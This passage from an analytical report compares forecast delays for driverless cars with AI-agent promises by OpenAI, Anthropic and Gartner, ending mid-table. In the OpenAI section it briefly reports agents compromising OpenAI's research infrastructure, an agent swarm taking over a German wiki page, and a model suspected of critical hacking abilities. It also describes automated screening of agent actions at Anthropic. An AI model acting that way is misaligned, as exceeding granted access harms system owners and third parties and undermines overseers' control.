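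Part of the problem was that companies decided for themselves which takeovers had been necessary for safety. Waymo simulated what would have happened without the driver's intervention and left out cases in which the car would have coped. If a cautious company told its drivers to take over early, its software looked worse. Companies also chose where to test, and their miles in other states did not count. Tesla barely appeared in the reports because it developed its system in customers' cars. The owner was legally the driver, so the DMV did not treat this as testing.

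Some companies also recorded too few disengagements to give a reliable rate. AutoX had one in 50,108 miles, which at the 95 percent confidence level is compatible with a true rate as high as one per 9,000 miles, close to Waymo's figure. In *The Disengagement Myth* (2020), Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt argued that the reports didn't meaningfully indicate whether a company was ready for commercial service. Vogt had an interest in saying so, but the later record supports his argument.

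Total test miles were a somewhat better guide. Waymo and Cruise drove far more test miles in California than anyone else in 2019, and they were the first to carry the public without drivers in San Francisco. A company drives a million miles only if it has a working fleet, a large staff and an intention to launch, all of which are hard to fake. Even so, ranking companies by miles would have missed Tesla, and it did not predict that Cruise would shut down.

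### Why it took so long

Companies had mostly solved ordinary driving by the time they made their promises. The remaining problems were individually very rare situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a mattress on the highway. There are so many kinds of these situations that a car encounters one fairly often. A demonstration on a chosen route includes few of them, which probably explains why the executives' own test rides misled them.

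Even if driverless cars are safe, proving it takes a lot of driving. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its death rate is about 3/*n*, so it would need to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. After a significant software update, the earlier miles may no longer count.

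Less severe crashes happen more often, so they allow safety comparisons sooner. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found that the driverless cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Tesla is at a much earlier stage and reports no injuries from January 22 to October 18, 2026, according to 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Over roughly 2 million miles, that record would be compatible with a death rate about 140 times the human average.

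Regulation delayed driverless services, though less than the companies sometimes implied. Cruise needed a series of permits from two California agencies, and about 20 months passed between its permit to test without a driver and its permit to charge fares. But in July 2019, before it applied for any of these permits, Cruise had already postponed its launch because it wanted more testing. Waymo started in Arizona, which required much less, and was still almost two years late. Tesla has stayed in Texas and Florida, which are also comparatively permissive.

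Permits matter more once the product exists. Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla's supervised driving system would probably be approved in Europe and China in February. By the autumn it had approval in nine EU countries, and in December Musk was hoping for approval in China that month, according to 苏 and 刘. The US road safety regulator sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified that the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, meets federal standards.

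A single accident can undo years of progress. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented what happened. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide, and Vogt resigned within a month. GM gave up on robotaxis in 2024. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

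Such accidents tend to come as a company expands. Suppose a car has one serious accident per 5 million miles on average. A test fleet that drives 100,000 miles has a 2 percent chance of a serious accident, while a service that drives 5 million miles has a 63 percent chance. The software is the same in both cases, so a pilot without a serious accident is weak evidence that the larger service will avoid one.

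Regulators can also restrict a driverless service when no one has been hurt. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. It filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. On November 5 three of its cars entered another closed work zone, and the next day one tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, starting November 11, until it can show that its cars handle such situations (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. The DMV imposed the ban by modifying Waymo's deployment permit, which left its service on ordinary streets intact (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

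### Does the precedent apply to software agents?

There are good reasons to expect shorter delays for agents than for driverless cars. A company can release an agent to millions of people overnight, whereas Waymo has to buy cars, build depots and open one city at a time. If an agent writes faulty code, a programmer can usually restore the previous version, which is impossible after a collision. Most office work needs no permit, and customers can try an agent on unimportant tasks first. Yildirim (2026), in *‘They’ve Had Their Fair Share of Issues’*, reports that Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, plans to commit over $10 billion to autonomous vehicles but says they should spread in a "slower" and "more deliberate" way than AI.

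These advantages are weaker than they look where mistakes are serious. If an agent sends a payment, deletes a company's only copy of its records or prescribes the wrong drug, the action may be impossible to undo. Quick release also spreads faults quickly, because every copy of an agent gets them at once. Unlike driving, most office work has no good record of how often humans make mistakes. Without a count of accountants' errors, for example, it is hard to prove that an agent is safer than an accountant.

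The arithmetic from *Driving to Safety* helps to show where an AI's reliability is easy to prove and where it is hard. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent makes a certain error less than once in 1,000 tasks, a company needs about 3,000 tasks without that error. A popular coding agent can complete that many in minutes, though the test works only if someone notices the errors. To show with the same confidence that an AI causes serious harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 prescription renewals, a regulator needs about 30,000 renewals without such harm. Doctronic's pilot in Utah received about 260 refill requests a month, so reaching that number would take almost ten years even if the AI completed every request.

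The delay ratios of 2 to 4 are therefore a reasonable starting point for promises about medicine, money or physical equipment, where somebody has to be convinced that harms are rare enough. They probably overestimate the delay for an agent that drafts code a programmer can discard.

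## OpenAI's roadmap for agents, 2024 to 2028

The roadmap of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a good test of whether software agents arrive with shorter delays than driverless cars. Since July 2024, its executives have made many public statements about when agents would work and how independently. These statements are hard to check, mainly because the wording is loose and sometimes changed between the promise and the result.

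### Five levels without dates

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a scale for measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists the scale's five levels: chatbots, which hold a conversation; reasoners, which solve problems as well as a person; agents, which take actions; innovators, which help with inventions; and organizations, which do the work of an organization. Executives told staff that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. Bloomberg described level 3 as systems that could act on a user's behalf for several days.

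OpenAI's scale predicts the order of its levels but not their dates. It also leaves out supervision. Axios pointed out that none of the levels mentions AI acting on its own initiative without human direction. By contrast, the standard levels for self-driving cars, which are similar, depend largely on whether a person has to watch the road. An agent that works for three days but asks before every purchase is at the same level on OpenAI's scale as one that never asks.

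### "Join the workforce"

Altman gave agents a date six months later. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first agents "may" that year "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". Kevin Weil, then the chief product officer, said ChatGPT would start "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms, as the computer scientist Cal Newport recounts in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*

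OpenAI released several agents that year, including these three.

| Agent | Release in 2025 | First users | Main limits at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (uses websites) | January 23 | US subscribers to the Pro plan | asks before orders and emails, declines banking, struggles with calendars and slideshows |
| Codex (writes software) | May 16 | Pro, Team and Enterprise plans | works in an isolated container without internet access, and users have to check the code |
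| ChatGPT agent (websites, files and code) | July 17 | Pro, Plus and Team plans | asks before consequential actions, 400 messages a month on Pro and 40 on the other plans |

At Operator's launch, less than three weeks after the prediction, Altman defined agents as systems that "can do work for you independently" (Willison, 2025, *Introducing Operator*). Willison gives the price of the Pro plan as $200 a month. Operator repeatedly took a screenshot of a web page, worked out the next step, and clicked or typed, until it finished or needed the user.

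OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) explains that the company trained the agent to ask the user before any significant action, though not before every click, and to hand over the browser for passwords and payment details. On email and financial sites, the user had to watch Operator work. The steps it could take alone were therefore mostly ones where a mistake did no harm, such as searching and filtering.

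OpenAI published test results on the same day in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025). On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on an ordinary computer, the model behind Operator succeeded 38.1 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for people. On WebVoyager, mostly simple tasks on live websites, it reached 87 percent.

OpenAI also tried a few everyday requests ten times each. The model put a shopping list into a to-do app in all ten attempts, but completed a search for a townhouse on the real estate site Redfin in only three. It found a concert hall for hire in eight attempts when the request included hints about how to use the website, and in three without them. Even ten successes in ten attempts are weak evidence of reliability, because they are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a model that fails about one time in four.

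Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) observed that every task in the demonstrations was already easy without an agent. A user who has to supervise a grocery order may save little time.

ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browser with tools for research and coding. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), experts judged its work on a set of office tasks at least as good as a person's in roughly half of cases. It scored 45.5 percent on a test of editing spreadsheets, compared with 71.3 percent for people. OpenAI did not add it to the Enterprise plan, which large companies use, until August 8, according to the release notes in *ChatGPT agent* (2025). That left less than five months of 2025 for it to change those companies' output.

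### Did the prediction fail?

A year after Altman's statement, Newport argued that none of this had happened. His main complaint was that the agents were too unreliable to take over major parts of anyone's job. In one example, ChatGPT agent spent fourteen minutes trying to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. OpenAI's own trials in January had gone badly on the same kind of site. Newport grants that coding agents worked well, but says that nothing equivalent appeared for other types of work. He also quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought "Decade of the Agent" was more accurate than "year of the agent".

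OpenAI released the products on time. If the prediction was only that OpenAI would release an agent that could fill in forms and make bookings, it came true after 17 days, with a year allowed, for a delay ratio of about 0.05. Newport also mistakenly dates the success of coding agents to "previous years". Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released the competing Codex agent that May. The best evidence for Altman's prediction therefore appeared in the year he had named.

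Heavy use came later, even inside OpenAI. At the start of 2026 the median researcher there used coding agents "only in modest amounts", according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). If agents had materially changed any company's output by then, the change would probably have appeared first at a company that makes them. The agents' total running time in OpenAI's research organization did not overtake the staff's working time until June 2026 or later. If passing that threshold counts as joining the workforce, the delay ratio is at least 17 / 12, or about 1.4. Nobody named the threshold in advance, so the ratio is only illustrative, but it is well below the ratios of 2 to 4 for driverless cars. Willison (2026), in *Research acceleration*, writes that 2026 was the year agentic engineering took off at OpenAI, as it did for almost everyone else.

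Altman's wording lets both sides claim to be right, because "may" could mean a 20 percent chance or a 70 percent chance. If agents did not join the workforce in 2025, a 20 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a 70 percent forecast gets 0.49, where lower is better. If they did, the scores are 0.64 and 0.09. Altman never gave a probability, so his forecast can't be scored this way. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025) quotes him making a bolder version of the claim, that 2025 was when "agents will work".

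Altman's prediction is vague about the event as well as its probability. He did not say how many companies would have to change, or by how much, so whether the prediction came true depends on the thresholds a scorer chooses.

| Possible meaning of the prediction | True by the end of 2025? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI sells an agent that can do office tasks | yes, from January |
| Agents do useful programming work at some companies | yes, as Newport accepts |
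| The median OpenAI researcher relies on agents every day | no, this came during 2026 |
| Agents take over major parts of most office jobs | no |

The first meaning is the easiest to score but the least informative about autonomy, because Operator had to ask before doing anything important. Operator also fell short of the agent level on OpenAI's own scale, where an agent works for days. More than a year after Operator's release, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that models able to work alone for a couple of days were not "very far" away, according to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*.

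### An intern by 2026 and a researcher by 2028

OpenAI set two goals for automating its own research in the livestream *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (October 28, 2025). Pachocki said the company was planning for AI research interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026, and a system capable of "autonomously delivering on larger research projects" by March 2028. Altman called both goals "plausible" but admitted that OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably". In a summary on X, he added that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

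The Information called this a "very specific prediction". OpenAI gave specific dates but did not say what would qualify a system as an intern. Its descriptions of both systems changed over the following year.

| Date | Research intern, due September 2026 | Automated researcher, due March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | meaningfully accelerates researchers, using a great deal of computing power | delivers larger research projects autonomously |
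| March 2026 | does tasks that would take a person a few days | several agents tackle complex problems independently |
| June 2026 | – | AI may do "a significant fraction" of research, together with staff |
| September 2026 | does well-defined tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days | advances AI research under human supervision |

The March descriptions come from The Decoder, which called the first system an "autonomous" intern. The June description comes from *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). People have a larger role in the later versions. This change may reflect caution about safety as much as doubts about the technology, since Altman and Pachocki wrote that automating everything would be dangerous.

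Pachocki was using the "few days" standard about six months before the deadline, so OpenAI didn't invent it at the last minute. In his spring interview on the podcast *Unsupervised Learning*, which The Transcript Desk transcribed, he also said that an AI intern needs a specific instruction, such as an idea for improving a model, while an AI researcher can work for longer on a vaguer one. He did not expect that any system in 2026 could simply take the instruction "Go solve alignment" (work out how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend).

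The "few days" standard also gives a rough measure of how ambitious the first goal was. In the livestream, Pachocki said that models could do tasks that take people about five hours. If "a few days" means three eight-hour working days, the time horizon (the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time) had to grow 4.8-fold in a little over ten months, doubling about every four and a half months. Pachocki gave no success rate for the five-hour figure and based it partly on programming contests, where problems are much tidier than in research, so the real gap may have been larger.

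### The September 2026 declaration

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements." Its deadline was the end of September, which allowed 337 days. It took 313, a delay ratio of 0.93.

The best-known figure in the announcement is that, by mid-August, agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labor in the research organization. This figure measures how long the agents ran, though Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that it may sound like three additional researchers for each human one. An employee who leaves four agents running for six hours adds 24 hours, or three agent-workdays, even if all four produce nothing useful.

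The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of inference (the computing needed to run a model) a day, or more than $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. If another company paid $150,000 a year for each of its researchers, that would be strong evidence that it found the agents valuable. OpenAI's use is weaker evidence because the company calculated it at the prices it charges customers, and its own cost is presumably lower. Still, its researchers compete for computing power, so heavy use by the median researcher suggests that the agents are worth running.

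OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The text gives no intervention rate for longer tasks, though the definition of an intern includes tasks that take a few days.

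Some less prominent evidence is more convincing. Fewer researchers were asking for technical help in one of the main internal channels. Attendance at troubleshooting office hours had also declined, and one team stopped holding them so it could spend the time on other improvements. People stop asking colleagues for help when they can get it elsewhere, and a drop in these requests is harder to inflate than running time. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, although OpenAI says its computing power had grown significantly as well.

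The figures make it likely that OpenAI has a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. They are weaker evidence that it can handle several days of work, and they don't show how much faster research is going, which was the point of the 2025 goal. OpenAI says the data fit its staff's impression of a meaningful acceleration, but it expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest because work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck. The September definition sets no minimum for speed or computing power, so it no longer requires hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

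### A company grading itself

Gear Live (2026) noted that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. The more likely OpenAI was to declare success even if it had missed the goal, the weaker the announcement is as evidence. Suppose OpenAI was 95 percent likely to declare success if an independent judge would have agreed, and 50 percent likely if the judge would have disagreed, because it could choose a lenient definition. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.50, or 1.9, so an observer who had given the goal a 50 percent chance of being met should move to about 66 percent.

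OpenAI has accepted an outside judge when a definition affected another company's money. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) reported that in 2024 OpenAI's board alone decided whether the company had reached artificial general intelligence, and that Microsoft's license did not cover anything beyond that point. The agreement the two companies announced on the day of the livestream required an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration. No contract depended on the research intern goal, so no one had the same reason to insist on a panel.

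OpenAI had commercial reasons to report success, and it repeated the 3.1 figure in *The work now within reach*, an essay about its business. It had less to gain from reporting how often people intervened, which makes that number more credible, although evidence that humans are still in charge may reassure lawmakers. OpenAI says that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress in automating AI research. But companies can leave incidents out of their own reports. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose an incident in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki page.

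Meeting this goal on time is also a poor guide to how quickly agents will gain autonomy elsewhere, because OpenAI chose the tasks, employed the users and owned or rented the computers. It also needed no approval from regulators or insurers. The chip industry's roadmap was similar in that companies could largely fulfill it through their own efforts.

Even so, OpenAI had to restrict its own agents that summer. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. On August 7 it limited work on a model called Astra to more secure environments, because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power used for experiments on Astra-class models fell by a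 further 59.2 percent in the following week, but researchers moved most of that computing power to other models. These delays were far shorter than the one after Cruise's accident in San Francisco, since an AI company that acts as its own regulator can lift its restrictions as soon as it is satisfied.

### What would count as success in 2028

Altman said in the livestream that it was more useful to aim for a true automated researcher and "define what that means" than to argue over artificial general intelligence. Later descriptions do not specify how large a project the system must complete, how often people may step in, or who judges the result.

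OpenAI has already met its goal on the loosest reading of it. Altman and Pachocki's June version of the goal is for AI to do "a significant fraction" of the research. In August, agents accounted for 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays, or 76 percent of the combined time that agents ran and people worked. Yet high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities. A definition based on hours would therefore leave out most of the difference between an intern and a researcher.

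Pachocki's own distinction suggests a stricter test. Before the deadline, an outside evaluator could list 20 research problems, each stated only as a goal, such as making training cheaper without loss of quality. Each should take a skilled researcher two to three months. (If the time horizon was 24 hours in September 2026 and keeps doubling every four and a half months, it will reach about 420 working hours by the end of March 2028, or about two and a half months of full-time work.) The system would choose its approach, run the experiments and write up the results. Staff could stop it for safety reasons, but if they had to redirect its work, the project would count as a failure.

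Researchers who did not know whether a person or an AI had done the work would then decide whether it was good enough to use. If the system succeeded on 15 of 20 problems, that would show with 95 percent confidence that it succeeds more than half the time on problems like these; 14 would fall just short. Listing the problems in advance matters because a company that runs hundreds of projects can always find one that went well.

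A system could pass this test and still not be allowed to work unsupervised. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that deciding what is worth doing will be a key long-term role for people, so OpenAI may keep that decision for its staff even if the system could make it. The best public evidence of how much autonomy OpenAI grants its agents would be updates to two figures from September: how often staff intervene in the longest tasks, and how much of the planning they leave to agents.

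## Anthropic's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. The prediction included a number that outsiders could check, which OpenAI's goals for its agents seldom did. Amodei later called the prediction "absolutely true", while Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gave it an F, but the two verdicts are about different code.

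### The wording

Amodei made the prediction on March 10, 2025, while answering a question about jobs. According to the transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of the code.

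Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by some point between June 10 and September 10, 2025, and his "I think" suggests that he considered this more likely than not. His forecast for March 2026 is much harder to get wrong because he hedged it with "may," as Altman did in his prediction about agents joining the workforce. Amodei also said that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, settle its overall design and judge whether that design was secure. He expected AI to take over those tasks eventually, but gave no date.

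He did not say whose code he meant or how to count it.

### Whose code, and which code

If Amodei meant all code, he was far off. Six months after the prediction, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* cited AI-written shares of more than 25 percent of code at Google and about 30 percent at Microsoft. Those figures dated from November 2024 and April 2025, so they don't reflect any change over the summer, but a jump to 90 percent in five months would have been hard to overlook.

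The Information gave the prediction an F. Its reporters asked Claude, which estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code but only 20 to 25 percent of the code in production use. This is weak evidence because it was a chatbot's summary of surveys. The reporters also asked Rahul Sonwalkar, founder of the startup Julius AI, who said he would not have been surprised if AI wrote 90 percent of the code for the parts of a website that users see, but that the share was significantly lower for the systems behind them.

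*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, takes the more generous view that Amodei meant Anthropic's own code. It mainly counts merged code, meaning code added to a codebase that other employees may use. Based on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, it estimates that AI was writing about half of the company's merged code a little over seven months after the prediction, though a minority of teams had reached about 90 percent. If any useful code counts, including scripts run once and thrown away, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50.

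Amodei's own updates were less precise. In September 2025 he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. Later, in an interview with Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff, he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

| Code counted | 90 percent by autumn 2025? | Figures from 2026 |
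|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | no, probably 20 to 40 percent | no good measurement |
| Merged code at Anthropic | no, about 50 percent | over 80 percent in May |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | yes, on a minority of them | 100 percent for Claude Code in June |
| Any useful code at Anthropic | possibly | 90 percent or more |

### The delay ratio

Redwood Research expected AI to write 90 percent of code at Anthropic, under a reasonable definition, 9 to 15 months after Amodei's prediction. The midpoint of Amodei's range is 4.5 months, so the delay ratio would be between 9 / 4.5 = 2 and 15 / 4.5 = 3.3. Using the upper end of his range, six months, the ratio would be between 1.5 and 2.5.

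Ratios of 2 to 3.3 look similar to those for driverless cars, even though Anthropic needed no permits and was predicting how its own staff would use its own product. But Amodei's deadline was short, so the delay would be only 4.5 to 10.5 months, whereas Waymo and GM were years late.

Redwood Research also converts the prediction into a probability. If Amodei's median was 4.5 months, he implied about a 65 percent chance that the prediction would come true within six months. It didn't, so his Brier score is 0.65 squared, or 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by giving even odds. Redwood Research estimates that its own expectations would have beaten his by "a little over 1 bit", which means they gave slightly more than twice as much probability to what happened. Amodei's implied chance of a miss was 35 percent, so Redwood Research's must have been a little over 70 percent.

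### The figures from 2026

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code and that he had written none himself for more than two months. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported a lower figure from a company spokesperson, 70 to 90 percent, and about 90 percent for Claude Code itself. Soon afterwards Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic (*Dario Amodei*).

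The most careful figure came in June, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's launch in February 2025. According to a footnote, the figure of 90 percent or more that Anthropic's leaders had been using includes scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent may be an underestimate, because Anthropic can't trace every line to its author and some of the untraced lines came from other automatic tools. That month Cherny told an audience that Claude Code was "100% written by Claude Code", according to Fortune (2026).

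Fourteen months after the prediction, the AI-written share of merged code at Anthropic had not clearly reached 90 percent. If the true share was below that in May, the delay ratio is already above 3, near the top of Redwood Research's range. But the share rose very quickly, from under 10 percent to over 80 percent in about fifteen months. A forecaster who had expected it to rise by a few percentage points a year would have been much further off than Amodei.

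Redwood Research concludes from this that Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks deserve little trust, even on a plain question about his own company. It does believe specific claims in Anthropic's system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks, because more people check them before release. The 2026 figures fit this view, since the spokesperson's range held up better than Cherny's post. However, this approach works better for facts than for conclusions. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on AI research in a formal Anthropic risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey of a small sample of staff.

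Evidence for the rest of the industry is patchy. A study in *Science* in January 2026 examined over 30 million Python commits (saved batches of changes) by 160,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to Futurum Group's *100% AI-Generated Code*, AI had written 29 percent of the Python functions from the United States. Journal articles take months to appear, so the code was older than the publication date suggests.

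GitHub's traffic suggests that AI's share of code has risen a great deal since then. Developers made about one billion commits in all of 2025, but by mid-2026 the site was receiving 275 million a week, according to Anthropic, or roughly 14 billion a year. If people had kept making one billion and AI had made the rest, AI's share would be 13 / 14, or 93 percent. This is a rough upper estimate, because commits differ in size and some of the growth must come from new users and simpler kinds of automation. In March 2026, a year after the prediction, *Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball that was originally planned to mock Amodei, conceded that AI might well be writing 90 percent of new lines.

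### Why share of code is a weak measure of autonomy

In his interview with Amodei, Patel pointed out that compilers already write all the lines of software. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions that a machine can run, and nobody thinks of it as working unsupervised. Likewise, the share of code written by AI shows who produced the text but not who made the decisions. If a programmer specified a function in detail, rejected three drafts and corrected the fourth, Claude would still get credit for nearly every line.

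Amodei agreed. He called 90 percent of lines "a very weak criterion" and described harder ones. The next is AI writing 100 percent of lines, followed by AI doing 90 percent of all the tasks that software engineers do from end to end, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos, and then 100 percent of those tasks. He expects demand for software engineers to fall by 90 percent only much further along.

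The percentage also overstates how much human work AI has replaced, because AI makes code easier to produce and so more gets written. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people were still writing as many lines as before, Claude would account for seven lines in every eight, or 87.5 percent, without having replaced any human work. It has replaced some, since engineers like Cherny stopped writing code, but much of the new code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years, which is presumably why nobody had started on them.

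Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In its March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI, and the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that the extra code implies researchers are more than twice as productive, provided each line is as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagree. Redwood Research had guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code. The *Science* study found a gain of 3.6 percent, all of it among experienced developers.

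Productivity rises less than code output partly because engineers spend only some of their time writing code. If an engineer spends 60 percent of the working day writing code and that part becomes eight times as fast, the same work takes 0.4 + 0.6 / 8 = 0.475 of a day, so the engineer is only 2.1 times as productive. Even if writing code took no time, the engineer would be only 2.5 times as productive. Anthropic reports that one of the remaining tasks, human code review, has already become a bottleneck.

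In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing how its research work is divided between people and AI, which is a better measure of autonomy than the share of code AI writes. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude collaborated on more than 90 percent of that work in August but "led" only 26 percent, up from 1 percent in March, and was not fully autonomous in any part. A reader who knew only that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code would probably have guessed that it led much more of the work.

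However, according to the same report, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and the company screened each action before the agent could carry it out. In August, it screened more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000. People cannot review a billion actions a month, so nearly all of the screening must be automatic. Claude is therefore already working autonomously on a very large scale inside Anthropic, in the sense that it acts without a person approving each step, though people still choose most of the goals.

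### Anthropic's longer forecasts

The 90 percent prediction is one of several that Anthropic and its leaders have made about what AI will be able to do. Most of the others are too vague to score or not yet due.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Result by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy" | no date | cannot be scored |
| February 2025 | Claude does hours of expert-level work independently | 2025 | roughly true in software |
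| March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of code | June to September 2025 | missed, except on some teams |
| March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | not at Anthropic as a whole, but "may" protects it |
| 2025 | powerful AI | early 2027 | not due |
| January 2026 | AI does most or all software engineering from end to end | July 2026 to January 2027 | earliest date missed |
| May 2026 | AI fully trains its successor (over 60 percent likely) | end of 2028 | not due |

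The 2023 forecast comes from a pitch deck for investors. The words "could begin" commit Anthropic to very little, because automating a single call center might count. The deck also contained a bolder claim, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up in later cycles. Nobody can test that claim until models from 2027 and later are released.

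Anthropic's February 2025 announcement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet included a three-stage timeline. Claude would assist people in 2024, collaborate with them in 2025 by doing hours of expert-level work independently, and by 2027 find solutions that would have taken teams years. METR's tests give some support to the second stage. By Anthropic's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle software tasks that take people about an hour and a half, and a model released a year later could handle 12-hour tasks. If task length grew steadily between the two releases, it would have been about seven hours at the end of 2025. However, these figures are for tasks the models complete 50 percent of the time, which is a low bar for matching an expert, and they cover only software.

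"Powerful AI" is Anthropic's term for something much more ambitious than AI that writes 90 percent of code. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei described models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any job that a person can do remotely. He expected them in two, three or "maybe four years", with 70 or 80 percent confidence. Redwood Research reports that Anthropic expects powerful AI by early 2027, which is the start of Amodei's range. Someone who plans around the company's date is therefore using its chief executive's most optimistic case. If powerful AI has not arrived by early 2027, Amodei's own forecast could still come true, because his range runs until March 2029.

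The next forecast to come due is from January 2026, when Amodei said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. That period ends in late January 2027. Talking to Patel soon after Davos, he expected end-to-end coding in "one or two years", about twice as long. In August, Claude had the lead role in 26 percent of the work measured at Anthropic, which makes "most" look doubtful even there, although that figure covers research as well as engineering and was rising quickly.

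Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made the forecast about AI training its successor. Clark gave a deadline and a probability, so the forecast can be scored. A probability of exactly 60 percent would give him a Brier score of 0.16 if it happens by the end of 2028 and 0.36 if it does not. Someone will first have to define "fully", preferably before the deadline, because an AI could run every step of the training while people still chose the goal, paid for the computers and decided whether to release the result.

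## Gartner's forecasts of agent adoption and measured use

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly predicted their own products and their own employees' work. Gartner, the analyst firm whose forecast for online trade in 2004 was much too high, predicts what other companies and governments will do with agents. The trade press repeats its percentages, but most of them are hard to test because it is unclear what would make them true or false.

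### Six dated forecasts

Gartner (2024) predicted that agents would play a part in a third of interactions with chatbots and similar services by 2028. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) published figures for business software, decisions at work and canceled projects. In August, another press release, Gartner (2025), set a much earlier date for business software. Gartner (2026) covered governments.

| Published | Forecast | Due | What a scorer would have to settle |
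|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | a third of interactions with generative AI "will use action models and autonomous agents" | 2028 | what one interaction is, and how to count them across all providers |
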